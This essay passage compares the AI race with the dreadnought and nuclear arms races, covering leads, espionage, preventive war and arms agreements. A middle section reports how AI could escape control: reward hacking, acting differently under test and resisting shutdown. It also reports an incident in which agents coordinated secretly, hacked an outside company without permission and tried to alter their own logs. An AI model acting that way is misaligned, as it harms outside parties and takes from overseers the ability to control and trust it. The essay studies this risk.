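At today's pace, a follower that stays six months behind the leader lacks six months of progress. If both speed up tenfold, the same six-month delay amounts to five years of progress at today's pace, so the leader's advantage grows. If progress slows instead, the leader reaches the harder problems first and the follower catches up.

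In the naval race, progress did not accelerate further progress. Britain's lead of nearly three years in dreadnoughts gave it a head start in ships, but Germany could still recover by building faster. It would be unsafe to assume that a trailing AI developer could do the same if AI progress began to accelerate itself.

Five extra years of software progress would not automatically win a war, since, as Bauschard points out, weapons also need factories and trained operators. Cyberattacks depend much less on either, and Chan and colleagues say a modest lead could become decisive in cyberspace.

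AI could also speed up weapons research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the sensors would have improved as much as they would have in a century at the old pace, and the newest American missile submarines would face detection methods that their designers had not expected in the ships' lifetime. This is an illustration, not a forecast. James Fearon expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

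Copying could also shrink the lead. Distillation requires access to a model, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best systems private. Espionage would be harder to stop. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite strict security. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate and rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

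Theft would not make the two sides equal, though. A country that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and with a ninth of the compute it could run only a ninth as many copies. If progress were fast, the stolen model would also soon be out of date. Espionage would probably do more to limit a lead based on a few secret ideas than one based on compute.

Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI brings gradual benefits, a country that is behind has little reason to attack its rival's data centres, because it would lose more from the war than from waiting. If AI brings a sudden, decisive advantage, that country could lose more by waiting. Germany never faced that choice over battleships, since no single British ship could have ended its independence. Governments cannot yet tell whether AI's benefits will be gradual or sudden, and a country might attack because it wrongly expected its rival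 to gain a decisive advantage.

### A weapon that might not obey

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) identify three dangers in an AI race: a country may lose the race, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI itself. Britain and Germany would have recognised the first two. The third is new, and if it happened, it would not matter which country had built the AI.

They give several reasons why this could happen. Developers train AI partly by rewarding results, and systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training is also weak evidence of a system's aims, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour. Frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a very capable system might resist control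 even if it isn't hostile to people.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 makes part of this argument less hypothetical. The company had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on tests of their hacking skills. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions.

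The incident shows that a leading company could lose control of its systems for a time, and that the systems would try to hide what they had done. It does not show that the agents had long-term plans of their own, because they had been asked to hack. Investigators were still able to work out what had happened, but they might not be able to with a much more capable system.

A race leaves less time for safety, encourages secrecy, and gives the least careful developer too much influence. If ten companies could each build a dangerous system and nine held back, the tenth could still cause a disaster.

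#### Why a shared danger might help

Britain would have been safer if a German battleship had sunk in a storm in 1912, whereas a Chinese AI system that escaped control would endanger the United States as well as China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that no country gains when its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share methods for keeping it under control.

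The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if a Soviet officer could not launch a missile alone. Britain had no comparable reason to help Germany build or run its fleet better.

Some safety methods are hard to share with a rival, however. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that simple safety ideas were easy to pass on, but complex ones required close technical work and considerable trust because each side risked exposing its secrets. Sharing AI safety methods could be harder still. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, so a government might hesitate to give it to a rival.

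#### Why the rivals may disagree about its size

British and German officials could settle an argument about how many ships Germany would have in 1912 by waiting and counting them, but nobody can measure the chance of losing control of an AI system that does not exist yet. AI researchers were divided in a 2023 survey, with 40% seeing at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

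Even a modest disagreement about the risk of losing control of AI could lead two governments to opposite policies. Suppose each thinks that racing would raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that winning is worth 50 units more than coming second. Racing would then bring an average gain of 10 units. If losing control would mean a loss of 200 units, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to that risk. A government that estimates the added risk at 2 percentage points would therefore race, while one that estimates it at 10 would not.

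The less worried government may also suspect the other of exaggerating the risk to slow it down, as Berlin newspapers suspected Churchill. And some officials might knowingly accept a high risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that leaders could treat falling behind as worse than a double-digit chance of losing control, much as some people during the Cold War preferred death to communist rule.

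They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make a preventive attack less likely, since few leaders would risk nuclear war over something they did not believe in, but it would also make a safety agreement less likely. Better evidence of the danger could therefore lead the rivals to an agreement or frighten one of them into attacking, depending on whether they had already found a way to reassure each other.

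### Comparison with nuclear weapons

Most people who want a precedent for AI choose the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that this analogy appears to have won out over at least 50 others. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The nuclear analogy is useful because nuclear weapons could kill people on a huge scale, and there are decades of experience with their safety, inspection and arms control. It also highlights how few people make the decisions. Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of AI companies, who can release models that other people might use to harm millions. The British decision to build eight dreadnoughts involved admirals, a divided cabinet and Parliament, so the naval race is a poor guide to decisions made by so few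 people.

The naval race is a better guide than the nuclear arms race to competition over quality, cost and industrial capacity. Battleships and AI models both lose value quickly when something better appears, whereas old nuclear weapons remain frightening, and a country with a few hundred reliable ones can deter a rival that has thousands.

| | Battleships | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
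| How long a design stays competitive | A few years | Decades | Months |
| What a larger stock adds | A better chance in battle | Little, once each side can destroy the other | More AI workers from more chips |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Power stations and medicine | Most of the economy |
| Worst accident | The loss of a ship and its crew | A nuclear explosion or an accidental war | Possibly a worldwide loss of control |
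| Spread to small groups | Very unlikely | Difficult, because materials are scarce | Easier, because people can copy software |

The nuclear and naval histories support much the same lesson about arms limits. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports the conclusion that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Germany had the same objection to Churchill's proposed naval holiday. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw an advantage in stopping others.

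The bombing of Hiroshima had also shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Hatz notes that there is no similar agreement about the risks of AI. In this respect AI is more like the dreadnought, because experts had to estimate how much dreadnoughts would matter in a future war before any large battle had tested them.

Neither the dreadnought race nor the nuclear arms race involved a weapon that could improve itself or pursue its own aims. A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, but it cannot copy itself to another country or hide its mistakes from inspectors. The history of nuclear safety is still a better guide to those problems than naval history, because it at least concerns accidents that would harm both rivals.

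In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies because people turn to history for orientation and usually come away reassured, having chosen stories that ended tolerably well. The nuclear arms race, for instance, ended without a nuclear war. The naval race is less open to this objection, since it ended in a war that killed millions, but it can still give false comfort. Britain stayed ahead and was on the winning side, so an American reader might conclude that the leader in AI would also survive the worst outcome. Being ahead would not protect the leader if it lost control of its own systems.
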